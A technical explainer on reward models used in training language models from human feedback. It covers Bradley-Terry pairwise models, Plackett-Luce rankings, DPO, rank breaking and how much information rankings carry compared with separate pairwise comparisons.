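# Extending pairwise reward models to rankings, ties and stated preference strength

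## Pairwise reward models and what a single choice leaves out

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, and its developers train it to agree with human judgements. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an optimizer adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. To provide the judgements, an annotator usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Annotators could often give more information by ranking several responses, marking two as equally good, or grading how much better one is than another. Statisticians have models for each of these richer judgements, and most of these models build on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

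### From a choice to a trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF is mainly used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

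Annotators compare responses because, for qualities such as politeness, tone or safety, there is seldom one correct response that they could write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The resulting training record consists of the prompt, the two responses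 and a mark for the winner.

The reward model usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. The network scores each response separately, with the prompt in front of it, and the two scores are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

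### The Bradley-Terry model

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The reward gap between responses A and B is d = r(x, A) − r(x, B). In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that an annotator prefers A depends on the gap alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

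Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the average of the negative log-likelihood,

loss = −log σ(d),

where d is now the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step widens the gap in the winner's favour, with a force proportional to 1 − σ(d). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this weight as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the model already has in the right order. The weight is 0.50 at a gap of 0 and 0.12 at a gap of 2, but 0.88 for a pair in the wrong order by 2. So the mistakes pull hardest, and confident correct pairs hardly pull at all.

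### Deriving it from noisy utilities

The logistic curve isn't an arbitrary choice. It follows from a small story about how people choose, which economists know as random utility. Suppose that at the moment of judging, the annotator's utility for each response is its reward plus some noise:

U(A) = r(x, A) + ε_A and U(B) = r(x, B) + ε_B

The annotator picks whichever utility is higher, so A wins when ε_B is smaller than ε_A + d. Now let the two noise terms be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution (also called the type I extreme value distribution), for which the probability of a value below e is exp(−e^(−e)). For any given value of ε_A, the chance that ε_B falls below ε_A + d is exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−ε_A)). It remains to average this over all values of ε_A. With the substitution t = e^(−ε_A), the average becomes

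∫ exp(−t) · exp(−t · e^(−d)) dt, for t from 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

That is the Bradley-Terry probability. The same argument works for any number of options. McFadden states the general result in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, for people choosing among many dwellings, and credits the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who had proposed it as a theory of choice.

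The noise can mean that an annotator wavers and might pick differently on another day. It can also mean that each annotator is steady but cares about things the reward leaves out. This is closer to McFadden's reading, in which the randomness describes what the observer can't see about the options and the people. The formula is the same in both cases. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* states that the formula requires the noise to be independent across options and across people, and to have the same distribution for everyone.

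Those are strong requirements for pairs of texts. McFadden also showed that when the unobserved parts of two options resemble each other, choice still follows the logistic curve, but with the gap divided by 1 minus an index of similarity. At a similarity of 0.5, a gap of 1 produces an 88% preference, compared with 73% under independent noise. Two responses sampled from the same language model probably share a good deal that the reward doesn't capture, so a fitted gap may partly reflect how similar the two texts are.

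### What the choices determine, and what they leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any choice probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows in a lemma that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore can't establish that a poem with a score of 5 is a better response to its prompt than a piece of code with a score of 3 is to a different prompt. Developers often shift the scores to average zero for convenience, which doesn't affect the choice probabilities.

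The unit of reward is a matter of convention too, though in a different way. If the noise were s times as large, the probability would become σ(d/s), and doubling every reward together with the noise would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish large gaps with large noise from small gaps with small noise. Lecture slides on the same model, Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, say the scale parameter "is not identifiable", so one sets it to 1. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on differences. This is imprecise, because taking differences removes the shift, while the convention about noise sets the scale.

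With the noise fixed, a gap has a definite meaning. Solving the formula for d gives

d = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability of preferring A. A reward gap is a log-odds of choice. If annotators prefer A three times out of four, the gap is log 3, or about 1.10, whatever their reasons and however much they care.

The fitted gap also depends on how reliable the annotators are. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability factor that multiplies the gap, so that a careless annotator behaves as if all the gaps were smaller. Standard training assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If half the annotators chose as the model predicts for a gap of 2 and the other half guessed, A would win 69% of the time and the best-fitting gap would be 0.80, even though the careful half's view of the responses had not changed.

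All this assumes that someone can observe p. In chess, where rating systems of this kind are best known, a modest number of players play a great many games. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in RLHF the "players" are responses, and there are about as many of them as comparisons. Most pairs are compared at most once. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes from this that the training data support meaningful comparisons only between responses, or features of responses, that similar comparisons connect.

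So the network has to learn the size of a gap from other pairs that look alike. If annotators split 60 to 40 over cautious answers against blunt ones, a network that recognizes the two manners will learn a gap of about 0.41 between them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes reward training as moving predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data. But a pair that resembles nothing else in the data has only one label, and its loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as the gap d grows, so no finite gap is best. The gap it ends up with depends on how flexible the network is and when training stops. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The classical proofs that estimates converge to the right values don't directly apply here. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*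 (2024) traces them to work by Ford in 1957 on a fixed set of competitors, and explains that later theory for deep networks doesn't carry over as it stands, because one network has to score both sides of every comparison.

Large reward gaps are hard to measure even with plenty of labels. The statistical information one comparison gives about the gap is p(1 − p), which is greatest when either response is equally likely to be chosen. A hundred independent choices between responses with equal rewards estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.20. For a true gap of 3, the standard error is about 0.47, because nearly all the choices come out the same way. Gaps of 3 and 4 correspond to preference rates of 95% and 98%, which take many comparisons to tell apart.

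### Why the size of a gap matters

If developers used a reward model only to pick the better of two responses, the size of the gap wouldn't matter and its sign would do. Reinforcement learning uses the size. The usual objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

Here the reference model is the language model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the optimizer tends to find odd responses that score well for bad reasons.

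This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times the exponential of reward over β, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. For two responses A and B, the odds of generating A over B are the reference odds times exp(d/β), where d is the gap between A's reward and B's. Reward and β appear only as a ratio, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, the gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the optimal model's odds of generating A over B are 7.4 to 1. Doubling the gap or halving β raises the odds to 55 to 1.

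A uniform stretch of this kind is fairly harmless because a developer can undo it by tuning β, but no single value of β can undo an uneven distortion. For example, if three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the optimal model with β = 1 generates them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If only the top gap shrinks, so that the rewards are 1.2, 1 and 0, the shares become 47%, 39% and 14%. The order of the responses hasn't changed, so both versions would score the same on a test that counts how often the reward model picks the preferred response. Real optimizers reach the ideal solution only approximately, but they respond to the same ratio.

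Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They solve the equation above for the reward, which gives β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining expression can go into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the language model under training in place of π*, so training on preferences becomes a classification problem with no reinforcement learning loop. The reward is still there, as a scaled log-probability ratio to the reference model. Changes to the pairwise loss therefore usually have a DPO version, and a loss that distorts the reward differences affects the language model directly.

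### What one label leaves out

In the South African president example, the annotator preferred the careful answer to "Jacob Zuma", which gives training one bit of information. If a third model had replied only "Cyril Ramaphosa", that label would give no direct evidence about where the new response ranks. Some readers would put it first for its brevity, and others would put it second. The reward model's score for it would depend on what the model had learned about short answers from other pairs.

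Suppose the annotator now compares the bare name with the careful answer. Both are right, and a reasonable person might have no preference. Under forced choice, a format with no option for a tie, the annotator must still pick one, and the loss treats that win exactly as it treats the win over a wrong answer. Many such pairs with evenly split labels would bring the gap between their rewards back towards zero, but a single pair pushes it away from zero in a random direction.

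A single choice also leaves out how strongly the annotator prefers one response. An annotator might call the careful answer far better than "Jacob Zuma" and only slightly better than the bare name, but both judgements would look the same in the data. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on reward models for role-playing dialogue, argues that training has to capture the relative "distance" between two responses as well as their order. In the Bradley-Terry model, that distance depends on how often annotators agree. If 98 annotators in 100 prefer the version of a text without a spelling mistake, the gap in scores is 3.9, even if every one of them thinks the mistake trivial. A 70 to 30 split among people who feel strongly gives a gap of 0.85.

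Different methods address each of the three omissions. Plackett-Luce models use whole rankings, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models add the tie as a third outcome, and margins, weights, soft labels and ordered categories account for stated preference strength. For each method, it matters how much more the reward model learns from the richer judgements than it would from the same annotators' plain choices. It also matters what the method assumes about how annotators rank, declare ties or grade, because a wrong assumption can change the reward gaps unevenly and pass that error on to the language model.

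## Rankings as repeated choice: the Plackett-Luce model

Suppose an annotator ranks three answers to the question about the South African president, with the careful answer (A) first, the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" (B) second and "Jacob Zuma" (C) last. Three responses have six possible orders, and four have 24. Training a reward model on rankings requires a rule that gives each order a probability. The usual rule is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until one remains.

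*Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings*, the manual for an R package that fits the Plackett-Luce model, credits the model to R. L. Plackett and to Luce, the psychologist whose work underlies McFadden's choice formula. In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined a family of distributions over the orders of K objects, with up to K! − 1 free parameters, and applied it to election votes. The Plackett-Luce model keeps only one number per object. For four responses, it has three free parameters instead of 23, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking probabilities.

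### The choices, one stage at a time

Number the responses in the order of the ranking, and write r_k for the reward of the response in place k. At stage k the annotator chooses among the responses still on the table, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these choice probabilities:

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(r_k) / [ exp(r_k) + exp(r_(k+1)) + … + exp(r_K) ], for k from 1 to K

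The last factor is always 1 because only one response remains, so a ranking of K responses amounts to K − 1 choices.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The annotator puts A first with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. The exponentials for B and C add up to 3.72, so B comes next with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Under the model, annotators return some other order slightly more than half the time, even when the rewards are exactly right.

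### Luce's choice axiom

Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. If people choose the careful answer over the bare name with odds of 2.7 to 1 when they see only those two, the odds should still be 2.7 to 1 when "Jacob Zuma" or any other response is added to the list.

The exponential formula follows in a few lines, provided every option has some chance of being the choice. Pick one response, R, as a yardstick and let v(A) be the odds of choosing A over R. By the axiom, v(A) is the same in every set that contains both. Within such a set, each response's probability is then v times the probability of R. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

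P(choose A from the set) = v(A) / (sum of v over the set).

The same is true of a set without R, because adding R doesn't change the odds between the other items. Since v is positive, we can write it as exp(r), where r is the reward.

*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) presents the ranking formula as a consequence of this axiom. But the axiom covers only single choices, so deriving rankings also requires assuming that the annotator works from the top down and chooses among the remaining responses as if the earlier ones had never been there. The direction affects the probability of a ranking. With the same three rewards, the top-down model gives the ranking B, A, C a probability of 0.216. An annotator who worked from the bottom up, repeatedly discarding the worst response with weights exp(−r), would produce it with probability 0.179.

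The axiom itself is also open to doubt, most obviously when two responses on the list are near-copies of each other.

### Ranking by noisy utility

The same distribution also follows from a random utility model, without any sequence of choices. As in the pairwise case, each response's utility is its reward plus independent Gumbel noise. The annotator then sorts the responses by utility.

To see why sorting gives the Plackett-Luce formula, take the probability that A has the highest utility and that this utility is below some level m. Multiply the density of A's utility at u by the probability that every other utility falls below u, and integrate up to m. The result is

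[ exp(r_A) / S ] × exp(−S · e^(−m)), where S is the sum of exp(r) over all the responses.

The first factor is the probability that A has the highest utility. The second is the probability that the highest utility is below m, and it is the same whichever response has the highest utility. So the value of the highest utility is independent of which response has it.

Suppose A comes first. We learn only that B and C both have lower utilities than A. Because of the independence, this upper limit doesn't affect which of the two is higher, so B beats C with the same probability as if A had never been in the list. The same argument applies to each later place. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) give the proof by induction in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, a paper about sampling sentences from language models.

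In Luce's derivation, the annotator makes K − 1 separate decisions, while in the Gumbel derivation, the annotator forms a single noisy impression of each response and ranks the responses by those impressions. We can't tell from rankings alone which process produced them.

The Gumbel version also gives a quick way to simulate annotators. *PLR* (2026), which searches for good ways to order the examples shown to a language model, calls this method "perturb-and-sort". It draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 for each response, adds −log(−log u) to the response's reward, and sorts the responses from highest total to lowest. If the draws for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noisy utilities are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, and this simulated annotator prefers the bare name to the careful answer.

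Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Plackett-Luce formula is identical to the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. At each death, the Cox model compares the patient who died with everyone still at risk, much as each stage of a ranking compares the chosen response with those that remain. If U is a response's noisy utility, then e^(−U) behaves like a waiting time with a constant rate of exp(r), and a ranking lists the responses from shortest time to longest. The formulas match when the best response has the shortest time, although Nagpal's text pairs a better rank with a higher utility. The Cox model allows the rates to change over time as long as their ratios stay fixed. Nagpal argues that this assumption is likely to fail where opinion is polarized.

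### Pairs within a ranking

With two responses there is one choice to make, and the formula reduces to exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)], which is the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair inside a longer ranking also follows the Bradley-Terry model, because in the Gumbel derivation whether A ranks above B depends only on their two utilities, however many other responses the annotator sorts. In the example, A comes before B in three of the six orders, with probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066. These add up to 0.731, the logistic function of a reward gap of 1.

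Multiplying the pairwise probabilities does not give a probability distribution over rankings, because the products for all possible rankings don't sum to 1. For the ranking A, B, C, the product is 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, which is close to the Plackett-Luce probability of 0.486.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce probability | Product of the three pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
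| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1.000 | 0.873 |

The missing 0.127 is the probability of a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Three separate comparisons can produce a cycle, but a ranking can't, because placing A above B and B above C also places A above C. Dividing every product by 0.873 would make the column add up to 1, but it would define a different model, in which A ranks above B 76% of the time instead of 73%.

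Rank breaking splits each ranking into pairs and fits a pairwise model as if the pairs were independent, although pairs from the same ranking are not. This doesn't bias the estimates if the Plackett-Luce model is right, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that it makes them less precise than estimates from the full ranking formula.

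### The loss and its gradient

As with pairs, training minimizes the negative log-likelihood:

loss = Σ { log[ exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K) ] − r_k }, for k from 1 to K − 1

Each term is an ordinary classification loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) writes the total loss as a sum of cross-entropies, one for each stage of the ranking. At each stage, the correct class is the best remaining response, which is then removed from the list. In the example, the first stage contributes 0.408 and the second 0.313, for a total of 0.721.

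The gradient has a simple form. At each stage, training pushes a response's reward up by 1 if the annotator chose it, and down by the probability that the model gave it. The push is the observed choice minus the expected choice. For the ranking A, B, C with rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Second choice | none | +0.269 | −0.269 |
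| Total | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |

Losing the first choice pushes the middle response's reward down, and winning the second pushes it up by nearly the same amount. The gradients with respect to the three rewards sum to zero because the loss depends only on differences in reward.

If the rewards were reversed, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, the same ranking would have probability 0.024 and a loss of 3.72. The pushes would be +0.910, +0.486 and −1.396. This ranking is the least likely one under those rewards. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, prove that the least likely ranking is always the one that sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To hedge against unreliable rankings, they use a weighted average of the loss on the observed ranking and the loss on the least likely one. Because of their result, they can find the least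 likely ranking with a single sort instead of searching through all K! orders.

The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards because each stage contributes a reward, which is linear, minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. When each item's reward is a separate parameter, every local maximum is therefore also a global maximum. This guarantee extends to rewards that are linear functions of fixed features, the case Zhu and colleagues analyse, but not to the weights of a neural network trained end to end.

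Concavity doesn't ensure that the best rewards are finite, either. If the only data is the ranking A, B, C, spreading the rewards further apart always lowers the loss, as it does for a pair with a single label. Ford's conditions from 1957 rule this out by requiring that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains how the R package can guarantee this by adding a penalty. The package also allows ties at any stage of a ranking.

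### When the annotator ranks only some of the responses

Full rankings take effort, and the model handles several cheaper kinds of judgement.

The quickest way to label K responses is to name only the best one. The likelihood is then just the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model, exp(r_best) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of human feedback to language models at OpenAI, collected its labels this way. Annotators chose the best of four texts, because reading the prompt takes time and a longer list spreads that time over more options. The loss equation in the paper is missing a minus sign, so as printed it is a likelihood to maximize. The choices were noisy. On the sentiment and summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time,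 compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summarization.

A best-of-four label records that one response beat three others, but not how those three compare. The gradient lowers the scores of all three in proportion to their current probabilities of being chosen, so the highest-scoring loser's score falls most. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same likelihood for losers that have no order. They pair a response that follows all of an instruction's requirements with several that a language model wrote from versions of the instruction with some requirements missing or reversed. They also point out that the loss is the same as InfoNCE, a standard contrastive-learning loss that trains a network to tell a matching item from a set of mismatched ones.

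An annotator may also rank only the top m responses. The formula then stops after m factors, and Kool and colleagues state their theorem in this form. Responses that the annotator read but didn't rank stay in every denominator, because they lost each of those choices. The denominators must not include responses that the annotator never saw. For example, if the annotator ranks A first and B second with C in view, the probability is 0.486. If the annotator never saw C, the probability is 0.731. If a dataset doesn't record which responses were shown, a developer has to guess which probability applies.

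Sometimes the annotator picks out a group without ordering it. "A and B are the two best" covers the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C, so its probability is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. The annotator may still prefer one of the two, so this isn't a tie. Adding up the orders soon becomes impractical, because a group of ten has 3.6 million of them. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, derives this marginalized likelihood and rewrites it using inclusion-exclusion. In the example, this means subtracting from 1 the probability that C beats A (0.119) and the probability that C beats B (0.269), then adding back the probability that C beats both (0.090), which again gives 0.702. This method needs 1,024 terms for a group of ten.

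### Rankings in DPO

In DPO, the scaled log-probability ratio g(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) serves as the reward. The exact reward also includes the term β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is infeasible to compute. This term depends only on the prompt, which all the responses share, so it cancels at each stage of a ranking, as it does in a pair. Taking the exponential of the reward turns the term into a factor of Z(x)^β, which multiplies both the numerator and every term of the denominator. Rafailov and colleagues derive the resulting loss in an appendix. It is the Plackett-Luce loss above with g(y) in place of each reward, and with two responses it is ordinary DPO.

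In this version, a small gap in reward corresponds to a large change in odds. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, training has multiplied the odds of generating A over B by e^10, or about 22,000. In long texts, modest changes to the probability of each token can multiply to a ratio this large.

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) tested the loss on video captions in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*. Human rankings are expensive, and two flawed captions may have no clear order, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet take a good caption and add one error at a time, producing a chain of captions ranked by their number of errors. They then fine-tuned two small video-captioning models with three losses: ordinary DPO on the top two captions of each chain, a loss with the top caption as winner and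 all the others as unordered losers, and the Plackett-Luce loss on the whole chain.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also graded the trained models' captions from one to ten on four qualities. The Plackett-Luce loss scored highest or tied for highest on every quality, for both models and both test sets, but never beat the next best loss by more than 0.13 points. On one test set, for example, one model's relevance score was 7.67 with the full ranking and 7.57 with each of the other two losses. Ordinary DPO used only two captions per chain, so its lower scores may partly reflect having less data. The Plackett-Luce loss also gained little over the loss with unordered losers, which is the fairer comparison because it used the same captions and differed mainly in ignoring their order.

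## How much information a ranking adds over separate pairs

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise preferences, and a ranking of nine implies 36, all from one reading of the responses. These preferences provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons because some of them follow from others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C.

### What a ranking is worth in pairs

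The usual measure is Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine a parameter. When the information doubles, the variance of the best estimate halves. The calculation is simplest when all the responses have equal rewards, so that an annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model picks at random at every stage. When m responses remain, each has a 1/m chance of being picked, and the choice gives information of (1/m)(1 − 1/m) about each response's reward. Over all m responses this adds up to 1 − 1/m. The total for a single pair is 1/2, so a choice among m responses gives as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) pairs.

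A ranking of four responses consists of a choice among four, which gives as much information as 1.5 separate pairs, a choice among three, worth 1.33 pairs, and a choice between two, worth 1. The total is 3.83 pairs, although the ranking orders six. A ranking of three is worth 2.33 pairs and a ranking of nine about 12.3. These figures assume that the separate pairs are drawn evenly from the same responses and that the annotator judges each one afresh.

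A ranking of A, B and C gives less information than three separate comparisons because the same noisy impression of A affects its comparisons with both B and C. If the annotator happened to like A more than usual, A probably wins both, so the second win adds less information than it would in a separate comparison. When the rewards are equal, A beats both B and C a third of the time in a ranking, compared with a quarter of the time in separate comparisons. With unequal rewards, the overlap in information can be smaller. For the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, a ranking provides 84% of the total information in three separate comparisons, or about as much as 2.5 pairs.

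### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

A developer with a set of rankings can fit the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly or break the rankings into pairs. Zhu and colleagues say OpenAI used the second method, called rank breaking, for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback. They compare the two estimators in a simplified setting where the reward is a linear function of fixed features, which is like freezing a language model and training only its last layer.

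Both estimators converge to the true rewards if the annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model. With high probability, the error is at most proportional to the square root of the ratio of features to rankings. This bound covers only the differences between responses that the comparisons in the data test. It also loosens exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens, which fits the earlier observation that large gaps are hard to measure.

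The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K², where K is the length of the ranking, so rank breaking has the better bound. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. Their efficiency result says that as the number of rankings grows, both estimators become approximately normal around the true value, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. The result assumes that the Plackett-Luce model is correct, the features stay fixed and K stays small. Their printed formula for the information in the full likelihood should be halved, because it counts every pair of responses twice. In simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error as the samples grew, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

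When all responses have equal rewards, we can calculate how many independent pairs a ranking is worth. In the pairwise loss, the total push on a response's reward is then its wins minus its losses, divided by two. With four responses, the pushes from first place to last are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Their variance is 1.25, compared with 0.75 if the six pairs were independent. This is 1.67 times as large, so the six pairs are worth 6 / 1.67 = 3.6 independent ones. For a ranking of K responses, the variance is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if the pairs were independent.

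| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth in separate pairs, full likelihood | Worth in separate pairs, rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Rank breaking loses only about 4% of the information in a ranking of three, 6% in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine. With rankings of four, a developer could make up for the loss by collecting about 6% more rankings.

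The estimates are consistent because each pair inside a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the expected pairwise loss is lowest at the true gaps. The overlap between pairs adds noise but doesn't move that minimum. However, standard errors that ignore the overlap are too small. After 100 rankings of four equally good responses, the standard error of the gap between any two of them is 0.18, but software that treats the 600 pairs as independent would report 0.14. With rankings of nine, the true standard error is 1.8 times the reported one.

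Reward models don't usually come with standard errors, but the same miscounting affects training when a dataset mixes rankings of different lengths. A ranking of nine adds 36 terms to the pairwise loss but carries only about as much information as 11 separate comparisons, which add one term each. Long rankings therefore influence the network too much. When the rewards are equal, the best correction is to weight each pair by 3/(K + 1), or 0.3 for a ranking of nine. Averaging over the pairs overcorrects because it counts every ranking as one comparison.

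The order of the pairs in training matters too. In a ranking of nine, every response belongs to eight pairs. If a developer shuffles the pairs from all rankings together, one pass through the data trains the network on each response eight times, which can cause the overfitting that stopping after one pass is meant to prevent. Keeping the 36 pairs of a ranking in the same training step avoids this problem. The network then scores each response only once per pass, which takes nine evaluations instead of the 72 needed for separate pairs.

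Reward estimates that are precise on average don't guarantee a good language model, whichever estimator produced them. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the data contain. This happens because the data rarely cover some responses, whose estimated rewards can then be far too high. They propose using a cautious lower estimate of the reward instead, and they see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model as an approximation of this approach.

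### When the choice of pairs causes bias

The rank breaking described so far uses every pair that a ranking implies. Developers may keep fewer pairs to save computation or to get one clear winner and one clear loser per prompt. Whether the estimates stay consistent then depends on the rule for keeping a pair. They stay consistent if the chance of keeping a pair is the same whichever of the two responses won.

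Breaking a best-of-three label into pairs passes this test. If the annotator picks A as the best, the implied pairs are A over B and A over C. The pair A and B therefore appears in the data whenever either of them wins, and by Luce's axiom the odds between them are then the usual Bradley-Terry odds. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove a version of this that holds even when the choice of items to show depends on earlier results. They count the wins for A and for B in sets that contain both, and A's share of those wins converges to the pairwise probability at the same rate as for separate comparisons. The same reasoning applies when an annotator ranks only the top few responses, as long as the developer keeps the pairs between ranked and unranked responses.

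Other rules fail. The table gives the log-odds in the data that result from three of them when annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

| Pair | True gap | Neighbours in the ranking only | Best against worst only | Top two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.83 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.93 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.42 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

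If the developer keeps only the best and worst responses from each ranking, A and B form a pair only when C lands between them. That is much more likely when A is on top (the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.179) than when B is (B, C, A has probability 0.029). The remaining pairs therefore exaggerate A's lead over B, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would learn rewards of 3.00, 1.19 and 0 for A, B and C. In the last column, the annotator ranks the best two of three responses and the developer discards the third. The gap between B and C nearly vanishes, because C gets into the data only when annotators liked it unusually well.

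Collecting more data of the same kind or adjusting the penalty strength β doesn't help, because the distortion is uneven. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood avoids the problem because its denominator includes every response the annotator saw.

### Naming only the best

If ranking is laborious, annotators could pick only the best response from a large set. But the Fisher calculation suggests that a choice among m responses gives only as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) separate pairs, which is 1.5 for four responses, 1.78 for nine and always less than 2.

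Saha and Gopalan prove a limit of the same kind for a learner that decides after each answer which items to show next. The learner wants to rank n items, and each item has a weight equal to the exponential of its reward, scaled so that the best item's weight is 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final ranking must not misorder any two items whose weights differ by ε or more. If the learner sees only the winner of each set, the number of sets it needs is of the order of

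(n / ε²) · log(n / δ)

The set size, k, doesn't appear in this formula because its effects cancel, as in one of the paper's algorithms. The algorithm finds a strong item to serve as a common reference, divides the others into groups of k − 1, and adds the reference item to every group. Larger groups mean fewer groups, but only one item wins each time, so the algorithm has to show each group proportionally more often to get enough wins to compare an item with the reference. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

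Asking for the best m items in order reduces the number of sets needed by a factor of m, which Saha and Gopalan show is the best possible for algorithms that don't depend on how the items are labelled. For short lists, the gain in Fisher information is close to this factor. The top three of nine give as much information as 5.24 pairs, 2.9 times as much as the winner alone. Later positions add less because fewer responses remain to choose from, so a full ranking of nine gives 6.9 times as much information as its winner.

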